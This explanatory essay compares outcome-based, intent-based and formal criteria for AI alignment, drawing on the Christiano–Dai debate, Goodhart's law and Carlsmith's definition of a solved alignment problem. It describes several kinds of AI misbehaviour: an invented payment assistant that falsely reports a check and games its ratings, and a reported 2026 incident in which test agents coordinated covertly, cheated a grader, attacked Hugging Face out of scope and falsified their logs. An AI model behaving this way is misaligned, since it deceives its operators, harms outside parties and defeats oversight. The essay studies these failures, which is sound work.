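# Judging progress on AI alignment: outcomes or formal criteria

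## Three ways to judge whether an AI system is aligned

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that aims to build systems that do what people want and avoid what people do not want. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the modern concern, which is older than the term, back to at least 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire.

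Researchers do not share one definition of alignment. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, a survey of the field, describe it as making systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and they focus more on a system's objectives than on its capabilities. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement with more than 100 contributors, note that not all published definitions are compatible. A common one requires an AI's goals, values and behaviour to be consistent with what its creators or operators intend. But scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so much research in practice uses a shorter definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". The word also covers quite different aims, which Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026),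 in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, sort into performing tasks reliably, having good effects on society and avoiding an AI takeover.

The short formula does not specify what counts as evidence. Someone who wants to know whether a system behaves as intended can look at its effects, examine what it was trying to do, or check whether it has a mathematically defined property. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same system.

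### Effects, intentions and formal properties

An outcome-based criterion tests alignment by comparing what a system does and brings about with what people want. Results are what people ultimately care about, but they also depend on luck, on other people and on when one stops counting. Großmann argues that bad outcomes alone cannot show misalignment. An aligned system may do harm by accident or through events outside the model, and a misaligned one may happen to do none. He imagines an AI system that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, the system looks aligned. If Transformers later contribute to severe harm, a test based on eventual consequences would relabel the system as misaligned. Negligence law avoids this problem by judging an act on what people could have known when it happened. Großmann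 wants alignment judged in the same way, against a target set in advance. His objection has less force if the person applying an outcome-based criterion specifies beforehand which results she wants and by what date she will count them.

A system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, so an honest mistake does not count against it. The researcher Paul Christiano defined alignment this way in 2018. This is hard to judge because nobody can directly observe the operator's intention or whatever functions as an intention in the system. The operator's intention might be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, a consequence she expected or a result she would have endorsed. Großmann points out that people easily reconstruct it afterwards, so that almost any harm can be called "unintended". The system's intention has to be inferred from its behaviour, its internal activity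 or the reasoning it writes out as it works. Written reasoning can provide useful evidence. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, one agent wrote that the exploit was outside the intended scope, that other agents were doing it, and that it should continue. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, called this a misalignment incident, under a definition that does not depend on how much harm followed.

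A formal criterion judges alignment by whether an objective, a policy or a program has a mathematically stated property. A policy is the rule, written down or not, by which a system chooses actions in each situation. A chatbot's policy is how it chooses its next reply based on the conversation so far, usually with some randomness. "The program never sends money without a signature" is a property of a program. A proof of this property would cover every situation that the proof's assumptions allow, including those nobody has tried.

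Formal criteria depend on a specification, a written and checkable statement of what a system must or must not do. Casper and colleagues borrow a distinction from engineering between specification, verification and validation. Specification defines the behaviour people want, verification checks whether the system meets the specification, and validation checks whether the specification meets the needs of the user, the developer or society. A system can fully meet a specification that would fail validation.

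### One assistant, three scores

This example and its numbers are invented. A small furniture maker lets an AI assistant handle its payments. The owner has given it one written rule: no payment above €5,000 leaves the account without her approval. She watches it for 100 runs, each covering one day's invoices, and it never breaks the rule.

In 88 runs, everything goes as the owner wanted. In 7 runs, the assistant pays a small invoice twice because the supplier sent it by both post and email, and the assistant took the copies for two orders. In the remaining 5 runs, a supplier has announced a new bank account. The assistant doesn't check the account number, tells the owner that it has, and asks her to approve a large payment. She approves it because of that report, and the money goes to the wrong account. The assistant had recorded the check in its own log as still to do, so its false report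 was not a mistake.

| Criterion | 88 good runs | 7 double payments | 5 false reports | Runs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based: did the owner get the result she wanted? | pass | fail | fail | 88 |
| Intent alignment: was the assistant trying to do what she wanted? | pass, as far as anyone can tell | pass | fail | 95 |
| Formal: did the approval rule hold? | pass | pass | pass | 100 |

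The outcome-based score of 88 combines dishonesty and incompetence, which the owner would surely want to keep separate. Casper and colleagues define dishonesty as an assertion contrary to what the system internally "believes", and incompetence as a failure to form accurate "beliefs" (the quotation marks are theirs). By these definitions, the double payments are incompetence and the false reports are dishonesty. Improving the system's reading would fix the double payments but not the false reports, and might even make those reports more convincing.

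The 95 for intentions is an upper bound, and it depends on a log that happens to be clear. Some of the 88 good runs may also contain false reports, about account numbers that the assistant never checked but that happened to be right, and the results would not reveal them. A percentage may also be the wrong kind of answer. An owner whose bookkeeper had lied to her on five days out of a hundred would hardly call him 95 percent honest; she would want to know what he does when nobody is looking. On this view, the five runs are evidence about the assistant as a whole, and they show that it is not aligned.

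The perfect formal score is correct but of little use to her, because the rule held even in the five runs where the assistant got approval through a false report. She can write a better rule, for example that no request for approval may claim a check that the log does not show. Those five runs would then fail, and the formal score would drop to 95. The score for intentions is also 95, but the new rule doesn't measure intentions, since an assistant that got the log entry wrong by honest mistake would fail too. A further rule against double payments might catch the other seven. Each added rule brings the formal criterion closer to the outcomes she cares about, as long as she anticipates the failure and can describe it in terms a program can check.

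The outcome-based criterion and intent alignment both compare the assistant with "what the owner wants", which can mean either what she asked for or the goals her request is meant to serve. Each meaning gives two conditions, one about what the assistant intends and one about what it achieves. People have called systems aligned on the basis of each of these four conditions.

| | What the owner asks for | The owner's true goals |
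|---|---|---|
| The assistant intends it | It tries to pay every invoice on the day it falls due. | It tries to keep the firm solvent. |
| The assistant achieves it | Every invoice goes out on the day. | The firm stays solvent. |

In an ordinary month, all four are true. When cash is short, the assistant may pay every supplier on time and leave nothing for wages. It has then intended and achieved what she asked for, but harmed her true goal. If it had delayed a payment on its own judgement, it would have served that goal but disobeyed her.

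Christiano's definition belongs in the upper left cell. Outcome alignment, which means that a system's effects match what people want, belongs in the lower row, though people who use the term differ over which column they mean. The columns are separate because an owner may have a goal without wanting the assistant to pursue it. She may dearly want her son to pass his exams, for example, but not want the payments software to work toward that. Some would merge the columns because an owner can want the assistant to work out her deeper goals and act on them, but many owners would not ask for this. The table could also have more columns. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Großmann follows here, treats instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as separate things a system might be aligned with.

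### Rewards, proxies and Goodhart's law

The criteria above are for judging a finished system. Developers also need a measure of success during training, when the choice of measure changes the system.

A reward is a number that scores what a system does, and reinforcement learning adjusts the system's policy to make actions with high rewards more likely. The true reward measures how good a result really is for the people concerned. For most tasks nobody can write it down, so developers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a rating, a test score or a learned reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) writes the true reward, which no one observes, as $r^*(x,y)$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ is the system's output. It writes the proxy, which is built from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks, as $\tilde{r}(x,y)$. The proxy can give outputs different scores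 from $r^*$, but it is misspecified if it does not rank them in the same order.

The furniture maker can easily supply a proxy by rating each run in the evening from the assistant's own report. She marks down the 7 double payments, which she can see in the list, but marks up the 5 runs with false reports, because the supplier will not complain for another month. She therefore counts 93 good runs when there were only 88. Her most serious error is in how she ranks the reports, since she would have rated an honest "I have not checked this account number" below the false assurance.

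Now suppose a developer trains the assistant on these ratings, and it starts describing the double payments as two separate orders. Her ratings rise from 93 to 100. The number of good runs stays at 88, the approval rule still holds, and the number of runs without deception falls from 95 to 88. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal behind it.

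Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general observation behind such cases. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* quotes the usual wording, which comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the standard example of school tests. Scores are a good guide to ability until teachers start to teach to the test, and the more they do so, the less the scores reflect ability.

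*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of this problem from a strong one by how well the proxy tracks the goal among cases with very high proxy scores. In the weak form, the correlation among these cases shrinks towards zero and further optimisation becomes useless, while in the strong form it turns negative and further optimisation makes the real results worse. The form depends on how prone the gap between proxy and goal is to extreme values, relative to the goal itself. The furniture maker's case resembles the weak form, since her number of good runs stays at 88. If the assistant also stopped checking account numbers on other days, because only the report is rewarded, her case would be the strong form.

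Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, relies on a proxy of this kind. People compare a model's outputs and say which they prefer. In the standard version, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences, and developers then train the chatbot towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The comparisons are an imperfect proxy for what is good for people, and the reward model is an imperfect proxy for the comparisons. Ji and colleagues point out that annotators' backgrounds introduce biases, that some tasks are too complex for a person to evaluate, and that it is difficult to capture a diverse society's values in a single reward model. Casper and colleagues note that training on approval can also teach a chatbot to pander to the opinions of the person it is talking to.

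### A system's alignment and a field's progress

Whether a system is aligned is a separate question from whether alignment research is making progress, but people often answer one with evidence about the other. Suppose the next version of the payments assistant reads its post better and stops making double payments. Its outcome-based score rises from 88 to 95, and its score for intentions stays the same. The owner has a better product, but the gain may come entirely from general improvements in reading, and alignment research may have played no part. Now suppose a research group finds a dependable way to spot false reports. The field knows more than before, even though no assistant has changed and some will now look worse.

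*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a deeper obstacle to measuring the field's progress. Capabilities researchers can train a model and test it on a benchmark, but nobody can safely put a very advanced AI where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Alignment researchers therefore study proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models, and must judge what the results imply for the system they care about. The pieces of evidence are also correlated. Ten studies that share one flawed assumption are worth little more than one study, and a safety assessment that treats them as independent will be far too confident.

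Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the body of alignment research could be mostly correct or mostly incorrect at any given time, and that we may be unable to tell which. They base this on argument rather than measurement, and how much it matters depends on how dangerous the system is. Other sciences have survived long periods of error because later experiments exposed the mistakes. The furniture maker can find mistakes in a similar way, by waiting a month to see whether her suppliers complain. This doesn't work for a system that could cause a catastrophe, because the evidence would come after the harm.

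Goodhart's law applies to the field as well. Benchmarks influence what counts as progress. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), drawing on the researchers Dotan and Milli, argues that a test carries assumptions about what a successful model is, and that those assumptions lend legitimacy to some lines of research over others. If the whole industry adopted the owner's evening rating as its benchmark, researchers would report the rise from 93 to 100 as an advance. The paper also claims that for sufficiently complex objectives nobody can measure degrees of misalignment even in principle, because a reliable measure of the gap between proxy and goal would already be the better proxy that researchers lack. That seems too strong as a general rule. The owner's gap between 93 and 88 can be measured, though later and at more expense than the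 rating, and a slow, expensive check can still show how far a cheap one has drifted. The claim is more plausible where no such check exists, or where people disagree about what the right result would have been.

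## Should "aligned" mean that a system leads to good outcomes?

In April 2018, Paul Christiano published his definition of alignment, which counts an AI as aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. The definition came out of an argument with Wei Dai, an independent researcher who writes about the philosophical problems of AI safety. Dai thought it was too vague for a term so central to the field. He suggested measuring alignment by how much good a system would achieve, but Christiano refused and explained why.

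### What counts as trying

Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is doing her best for her employer. She may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or not know how much her employer would mind one. Teaching her more would make her a better assistant, but by his definition it would not make her more aligned.

Christiano gives the example of an AI that goes out to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, when she prefers oranges. Philosophers distinguish two readings of "trying to do what she wants". On the *de re* reading, the AI fails because buying apples is not what she wants. On the *de dicto* reading, which is the one he intends, it passes because it aims to do whatever she wants and is only mistaken about what that is.

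An AI that aims to do whatever she wants should still try to find out what that is, and ask about the fruit when the choice matters enough to justify the interruption. But the definition doesn't limit how bad the results of an honest mistake can be. Christiano accepts that an aligned AI might accidentally build an unaligned one while trying to build another aligned one.

He called his own definition extremely imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for an AI system, and he warned against assuming that a system is trying to achieve the objective it was trained on. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but it would be wrong to say that people are trying to maximise it. He thought "what the operator wants" was even harder to define, and he considered clarifying it part of the research problem.

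Dai also feared that people would misunderstand Christiano's narrower use of "alignment", and that this could lead to serious policy errors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, used the word for the whole task of building advanced AI that produces good results in the world. Someone who had learned the word from MIRI and then read that Christiano's approach might solve alignment would think he was promising far more than he was. Christiano answered that nearly all of MIRI's work fell within the narrower meaning, and that he had adopted the word only in 2017, after a MIRI employee suggested it in an email discussion.

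### A moral harm that the AI overlooks

Dai tested the definition by asking whether an AI would be misaligned if it simulated people in such detail that they suffered. Its operator would be horrified, but the AI has an incomplete picture of her values and doesn't think to ask whether she would object.

Christiano said the AI was not misaligned, because it is trying to do what she wants and has made a moral error. He contrasted it with an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone but is too weak to act. That AI is misaligned even though it has not yet hurt anybody. Its secrecy shows this, because it hides the plot knowing that she would object.

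Dai accepted that this made things clearer, but he couldn't see where to draw the line between an AI that is trying to do what its user wants and one that isn't. He imagined an AI with a hand-written procedure for working out what its user wants. The procedure generally works well but never picks up that she cares about simulated suffering. If that AI counts as trying, it seems that an AI with a somewhat worse procedure does too, and so on. Dai thought that at some point the errors must become so large or so odd that nobody would say the AI was trying.

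So he offered a formal version of what he took Christiano to mean. If an AI with infinite computing power would achieve X percent of the greatest value physically possible, call it X percent aligned. Dai used no symbols, but his proposal amounts to

$$\text{alignment} = \lim_{c \to \infty} \frac{V(c)}{V_{\max}}$$

where $V(c)$ is the value the AI would bring about with computing power $c$, and $V_{\max}$ is the most value that anything could bring about. The limit is there for a reason. An AI that does little good because it is slow has a low $V(c)$ today, but this shouldn't count against its alignment, and the limit removes it. Errors that more computation would correct also disappear. What remains are losses that no amount of thinking would repair, such as those from a procedure that will never register simulated suffering. The proposal allows for degrees, and nobody has to decide what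 "trying" means. It does need a measure of value, which is at least as hard to supply as an account of what the operator wants.

### Why an outcome definition takes in physics

Christiano first read the proposal as a version of a simpler idea, that an AI is aligned if running it leads to good long-term outcomes. He objected to using this idea to define a field of research, because almost all research relevant to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable, permanent loss) would then count as alignment research. For example, an experiment in high-energy physics might conceivably destroy the world. If an AI could learn of the danger from progress in physics, running the AI would lead to better long-term outcomes, so physics would count as alignment research.

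The same thing happens on a small scale in the invented case of the furniture maker. If her suppliers agreed to send each invoice only once, the double payments would stop and her outcome-based score would rise from 88 to 95, even though the assistant had not changed.

Christiano's objection is strong against using outcomes to define a research field, but her case suggests that it is weaker against using them to compare systems. If she compares two assistants on the same invoices, from the same suppliers, in the same month, any difference in outcomes must come from the assistants, or from chance if the month is short. Even a fair comparison, though, does not separate an assistant's aims from its abilities.

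The broad usage also has defenders. One person involved in MIRI's choice of the word later argued that researchers should focus on the outcomes they want, and that a precise technical concept is at best a rough proxy for those outcomes. He thought that if there were no word for outcome alignment, it would be very important to invent one. It is reasonable to worry that a field could solve a narrowly defined problem and still fail to prevent the disaster that motivated its work.

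One could try to exclude physics from alignment by assuming that the AI has infinite computing power, since it could then work through every possible theory of physics without human physicists. But Christiano pointed out that this assumption also removes most of the difficulties that people do want to call alignment. With enough computation, one could probably solve alignment by learning a very accurate copy of a human brain and running it very fast, which has little in common with any approach that looks promising in practice.

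Dai didn't see why this counted against his proposal. The fast copy of a brain would also be trying to do what its operator wants, so Christiano's own definition would call it aligned. Dai also didn't mind a definition that ignored competition between AI developers and limits on computing. Once people agreed on the basic idea, they could coin terms that took these into account, such as "competitively aligned" or "feasibly aligned". Christiano then said he had probably misunderstood the proposal and replaced his objection with a different one.

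### Aligned only in the limit

What an AI would do with infinite computing power implies nothing about what it does on the computers people have. For example, a hypothetical design might achieve 95 percent of the possible value with infinite computing power but only 10 percent with today's, while a second might achieve 70 percent with infinite power and 60 percent with today's. Dai's measure ranks the first design higher, but anyone who had to switch one of them on today would choose the second.

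Christiano suggested calling the property "asymptotic alignment" and keeping "aligned" for the system as people run it. He tried defining an AI as asymptotically aligned if, given infinite computing power and perfect information about its operator, including what she knows about the world, it makes the best decisions according to her preferences. "Preferences" is a placeholder for something nobody has yet defined, which would include what she would want on reflection, her beliefs and her way of making decisions. Dai's formula measures the value that results, while Christiano's definition compares the AI's decisions with the best ones given her preferences and beliefs. Under Christiano's definition, a physics disaster that nobody could have foreseen would not count against the AI.

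Christiano argued that the real system matters by pointing to the difficulties caused by an AI's imperfect model of humans. These difficulties vanish in the limit but seem extremely important in practice. Dai made the good point that the AI that overlooks simulated suffering has such an imperfect model, and that Christiano had said its error was not an alignment failure. Christiano's own definition therefore seemed to exclude the difficulties he accused Dai's of ignoring.

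Christiano answered by repeating the contrast with the AI that plots in secret. This doesn't fully answer the point, since both definitions excuse some errors that come from a poor model of the operator. But the two are not equivalent, because Christiano's definition is about what the AI is trying to do now, with the computing power it has. Suppose an AI saves computation by relying on a learned shortcut that has come to pursue a goal of its own, and that with unlimited computing power it would drop the shortcut and work out the right answer. This AI is perfectly aligned in the limit, but dangerous with the computing power it actually has.

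The cases come out as follows.

| The AI | Is it trying to do what the operator wants? | Would it do nearly all possible good with infinite computing power? | Has it done harm so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It overlooks simulated suffering, and more thinking would put this right | yes | yes | yes |
| It overlooks simulated suffering because of a fixed flaw in how it infers values | disputed | no | yes |
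| It relies on a shortcut with a goal of its own | no | yes | perhaps not yet |
| It is weak and plots in secret | no | presumably not | no |

### How wrong can a system be and still be trying?

Dai's question is hardest to answer for the AI in the second row, and Christiano didn't claim to have resolved it. He said that no one will build an AI that knows every relevant fact and so never makes a morally important mistake. He concluded that everyone who talks about "aligned" or "safe" AI must have some milder standard in mind, but said that nobody had yet offered a convincing one and that there might be no sharp line between success and failure. This is a fair reply to the charge of vagueness, but it leaves open whether the AI in the second row is aligned.

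Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, later made the same point using inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring what a person wants from how she behaves. If the program's assumptions about human behaviour are bad enough, it may infer something entirely wrong and then pursue it. Kosoy asked whether such a program is trying to do what the user wants and is merely mistaken, and how to distinguish being mistaken about the user's wishes from optimising something unrelated to them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who favours the intent definition, said that it depended on the details but that the program as Kosoy described it was not aligned. He granted that the matter was fuzzy.

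How a system responds to evidence that it is wrong may be a better test than the size of its error. The furniture maker's assistant mistook two copies of an invoice for two orders. If it stops paying when she corrects it, it made an honest mistake. If it has a fixed rule that two pieces of paper mean two orders and keeps paying despite her correction, it is hard to argue that it is trying to do what she wants. This test fits Christiano's requirement that an aligned AI should also try to learn what its operator wants, and it would explain why Shah didn't count the program that acts on bad assumptions as aligned. However, the test comes too late for errors that nobody can undo.

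People disagreed most about those errors. Christiano listed hard decisions that an AI might get wrong. For example, it might give in to someone who credibly threatens to blow up the world, make a binding agreement with a rival that its operators would later regret, or accept a risk of extinction that its operators would on reflection find too high. He counted none of these as failures of alignment. He argued that people would face such decisions with or without AI, and that the methods for getting them right probably have little to do with the methods for building an AI that won't kill everyone outright. Another participant had considered every item on the list an alignment failure, and expected a well-meaning AI to make one of these mistakes by default.

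Their disagreement was partly about facts. Christiano thought that an AI needs little philosophical skill to notice that a permanent, binding agreement is serious and to ask before signing. He found it implausible that an AI could be brilliant enough to do everything else but too stupid to notice this. Dai found it plausible, because the method Christiano favoured for building AI might produce more ability in some areas than in others. If Christiano is right, good intent is most of what safety requires, because a well-meaning AI will stop and ask where it matters, but if Dai is right, knowing that an AI means well tells us much less about what will happen.

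Rob Bensinger of MIRI took a position between them. He wanted "alignment" to mean that people can use a very capable AI for some ambitious purposes without accidentally causing anything they would consider terrible. Developers who got alignment right might still make a moral error, but it should not automatically become a catastrophe. This criterion judges outcomes but counts only catastrophes. It avoids the question of how large a mistake an AI can make while still trying, but someone has to decide which outcomes are terrible enough.

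### Two ways to divide the problem

Shah thought the choice of definition mattered because it determines how researchers divide up their work. One way is to define the behaviour people want from an AI and then find out how to produce it, which he called the definition–optimisation split. The other is to build an AI that is trying to do what people want and then make it competent enough to succeed, which he called the motivation–competence split. Christiano's definition of alignment covers the motivation half of the second split.

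Shah preferred the split into motivation and competence because it puts the urgent difficulty in one part, motivation. An AI that is trying to help can still make mistakes, but it seems much less likely to cause human extinction. Someone who starts by defining good behaviour has to both get the definition right and keep the optimisation from going wrong in new situations, and failing at either could be fatal.

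Dai agreed with many of the advantages but doubted that the urgent problems all lie on the motivation side. He worried especially about human values. An AI that sincerely wants to help might give people so much power so quickly that their moral judgement can't keep up, or persuade them with moral arguments that are compelling but wrong. Shah's split classes these as problems of competence, which makes them sound as if they can wait. Shah replied that a well-motivated AI should easily see that it ought to help people understand their own values and avoid drastic, irreversible steps in the meantime. Dai answered that helping is much harder than wanting to help, and that what counts as drastic or irreversible already depends on one's values. Christiano partly conceded the point. He regretted having written that the problems outside his definition were less urgent, because he thought a definition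 was a bad way to set priorities.

Dai's other criticism was that the two halves can't be cleanly separated. If researchers had a definition of good outcomes, they could use it with better and better optimisers, but motivation is harder to transfer to a more capable system. For example, a perfect imitation of a person who wants to help would have good intentions but be only as capable as that person, and there is no obvious way to make it more capable while keeping those intentions.

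Dai supposed that the imitation, given a superintelligent question-answering machine, carelessly asks a question that sets off a harmful process inside the machine, and the world ends. He asked whether motivation or competence had failed. Shah first said competence, since the imitation never wanted this to happen. When Dai pointed out that the combined system was no longer trying to do what its operator wants, Shah said that a system made of several agents may not have a single motivation. Christiano answered that the combined system is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such a question. This answer is reasonable, but it makes intent alignment a property of a system in a situation, so anyone who certifies an AI as aligned would have to say which situations the certificate covers.

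### Outcomes in hindsight

Unlike these arguments, Großmann's objection to judging in hindsight depends on when the outcome becomes known. He imagines an AI that invents the Transformer in 2000. The invention might look good in 2020 because of better translation, terrible in 2040 after a catastrophe, and good again in 2070 because of the diseases it has helped to cure, although the AI of 2000 is the same throughout. Anyone who judges the AI by its consequences has to choose a date at which to stop counting, and the idea of a good outcome doesn't determine that date.

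Großmann adds that the word loses its use as an explanation. If every harmful result is evidence of misalignment, then "the system did harm because it was misaligned" cannot turn out to be false. To test the claim, people need a way to find out whether the system was misaligned without relying on the harm.

Another of his examples shows a difficulty with his remedy, a target fixed in advance and judged by what people could have known at the time. An AI helps a drug company improve the way two proteins bind, and the work is harmless given everything the company knows. But a pathogen that depends on a very similar binding later emerges, or already exists unnoticed in the wild, and the same knowledge could now help someone do harm. If the pathogen did not exist at the time, nobody could have known. If it did exist, we have to specify who could have known. The company may have had no way of finding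 out, while a very capable AI with access to the right data might have worked it out had it looked. The operator's ignorance is therefore a weaker excuse for an AI that can foresee more.

The charge of hindsight largely does not apply to Dai's proposal. The proposal scores an AI on what it would achieve, so good or bad luck does not change the score, and it counts the whole future, so no one has to choose a stopping date. But no one can ever observe that score. An outcome-based criterion that people can apply has to use results they have seen by some date, so Großmann's objection applies to it.

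An AI system can also change the values people use to judge its outcomes, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". It is then unclear whether to judge the outcomes by the old values or the new ones. For instance, people who spend years working with AI agents may come to accept that such agents should decide more for themselves, and then approve of outcomes that would once have alarmed them. This is close to Dai's worry about AI that corrupts human values. It also affects intent alignment, because an AI that has talked its operator into wanting something is then trying to do what she wants. Fixing the target in advance would prevent this, but it would also rule out changes of mind that people make for good reasons.

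### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which was not one of the test's targets, and got into private records there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve because of an oversight in the test. They looked for another way to get a passing score and came to believe that Hugging Face might hold clues about how the scoring worked.

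This is an easy case under an outcome-based criterion, because an outside company suffered a break-in that OpenAI did not want. But METR also had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and it concluded that the agents realised the activity was out of scope and unethical. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the shared effort to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent judged the others' activity to be malicious and refused to take part.

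This is the kind of evidence that Großmann asks for. The agents recognized during the attack that they weren't supposed to be doing it, so no one had to infer this from the damage. If Hugging Face had blocked the attack in the first minute, the harm to it would have been trivial, but the agents' reasoning would have been just as incriminating. The same evidence is enough to answer Dai's question for this case. The agents made plenty of mistakes, including a large one about the test. They thought a grader would read their transcripts to check for cheating, but OpenAI had set up no such check. These mistakes don't excuse them, because they were right about the point that matters, which is whether they were supposed to be doing this.

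The agents only partly resemble Christiano's secret plotter. They worked hard to hide their cheating, which suggests they knew it was unwelcome. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that they seldom seemed to want to deceive humans. They were trying to fool an automatic grader that they believed existed. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

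The two criteria also differ on when things went wrong. The agents' main message board started on the evening of 8 July, and within hours they were sharing ways to cheat. By the morning of 9 July they had broken into a computing environment that another outside party was renting, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Someone reading the agents' reasoning could have raised the alarm on the first night, before either attack. Someone watching for harm to any outsider could have caught the break-in on 9 July, but someone watching only Hugging Face would have had to wait until 11 July. A defender of outcomes can reply that the delay depends on which outcomes one watches. OpenAI wanted a valid measurement of hacking ability, and it stopped getting one as soon as the agents began to cheat. That reply is good only if, before the test began, OpenAI had listed a valid measurement among the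 results it wanted.

Whether the outcome here was good also depends on when we stop counting consequences. METR describes the access that OpenAI gave its investigators as an excellent precedent. Suppose that such investigations become routine and one of them prevents a far worse attack in 2030. The events of July 2026 might then have good consequences on balance by that year, but hardly anyone would conclude that the agents had been aligned.

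It is harder to say whose intentions were at fault. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so a simple wish for a high score does not explain their behaviour. Shah's remark that a system of many agents may have no single motivation seems to apply here, since the agents sometimes coordinated well and sometimes obstructed each other. Christiano's definition still works if applied to each agent separately. An agent that recognised the attack as out of scope and joined in was not trying to do what OpenAI wanted, however small its part was. The definition works less well for an agent that did a harmless-looking piece of the work and never wrote down what it thought the work was for.

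The strength of the verdict on intentions depends on the transcripts. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far more text than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some activity was missing from the data. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. The agents showed little sign of disguising their reasoning, and one questioned whether anyone was logging its thoughts at all. This makes their reasoning much better evidence of what they were trying to do than it would be if they had expected investigators to read it.

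## Carlsmith's definition of a solved alignment problem

Christiano and Dai argued about when to call a single AI system aligned. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved from the funder Open Philanthropy to the AI company Anthropic in late 2025, has tried to define when people would have solved the alignment problem as a whole. He says they must avoid a bad AI takeover and also gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. Avoiding a takeover would be an odd thing to call a solution on its own, because people could do it by never building powerful AI. The two goals are hard to achieve together because pursuing the benefits creates the risk of a takeover.

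Carlsmith uses "superintelligent AI" to mean AI that is far better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task where that is possible. It isn't possible in noughts and crosses, for example, because people can already play the game perfectly. The AI doesn't have to be as intelligent as the laws of physics allow. The benefits are the good such AI could do if people let it, such as curing diseases or ending poverty. Because the definition refers to the "main" benefits, it allows safe methods that give up some of the benefits, for example by making AI systems run 10 percent slower.

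This criterion is based on outcomes and doesn't specify what the AI is trying to do. If Christiano's secret plotter were superintelligent, but people could stop it from carrying out its plans and still get it to do the work they wanted, the problem would be solved under Carlsmith's definition. He calls the definition "somewhat deviant" for this reason. He thinks that people who talk about AI that shares human values soon end up demanding AI that they could trust with unlimited power, and that this is far more than anyone needs.

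### From the notes of 2024 to the essay of 2025

Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, from August 2024, sets four conditions for solving the problem: people have avoided a bad form of AI takeover, they have built the dangerous kind of superintelligent agent, they have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and they can get a significant portion of those benefits from the agents they have built. The dangerous kind of agent makes long-range plans, understands its strategic situation and has superhuman abilities across the board. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (Carlsmith 2025) keeps this structure but changes the first and last conditions.

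The last condition became stricter and now requires that people be able to safely elicit the agents' main beneficial capabilities. Eliciting a capability means getting the performance the AI would give if it were trying its hardest to do the task in the desired way. An AI that could do excellent medical research but quietly holds back would fail this condition.

Carlsmith replaced "bad takeover" with "loss of control" in the first condition. He says an AI goes rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown or escaping from the computers it is meant to run on. Loss of control means that rogue AIs become the most powerful agents on Earth, and humans either die or lose their say in what happens. He likes the word "takeover" less because it suggests a single coordinated effort. Many AIs with different motives could go rogue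 separately, keep fighting each other and still end up with all the power, much as humans came to dominate other species without any group planning it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 went rogue by this definition, though the attack was nowhere near a loss of control.

The new condition also treats voluntary transfers of power differently. In 2024 a reader asked Carlsmith about a society that grants legal rights to AIs, which then lawfully acquire most of the wealth and political power while pursuing goals that humans find strange. Carlsmith answered that he would call this a takeover, and that whether it was a bad one depended on how valuable the resulting future was. But he said the question was pushing him towards counting only uncooperative takeovers. In the 2025 essay, a transfer of power that humans make without manipulation or coercion is not a loss of control. This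 makes the criterion much easier to apply, since no one has to evaluate the whole future, and it reduces the problem of judging in hindsight. However, people could consent to give away everything and still count as having avoided failure. Carlsmith accepts that this could be bad, but he considers it a separate problem.

The definition of "rogue" depends on what users and designers intended, and Großmann said people easily reconstruct intentions after the fact. Carlsmith admits that intentions can be unclear. For example, if a developer's written rules imply that an AI should lie to a terrorist about its abilities, and nobody who wrote the rules had thought of that case, it is hard to say what they intended. But if the rules implied that the AI should start killing people, the writers would quickly reject this. Carlsmith thinks that preventing such flagrant behaviour is often enough.

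### Avoiding, handling and solving

People can escape failure without solving the problem, so Carlsmith distinguishes three ways of not failing. The scenarios in the table are invented, and none involves a loss of control.

| | Do superintelligent agents exist? | Can people safely elicit their main capabilities? | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding | no | does not apply | Thousands of fast AI systems, each only slightly better than a human researcher, find a cure for a cancer. |
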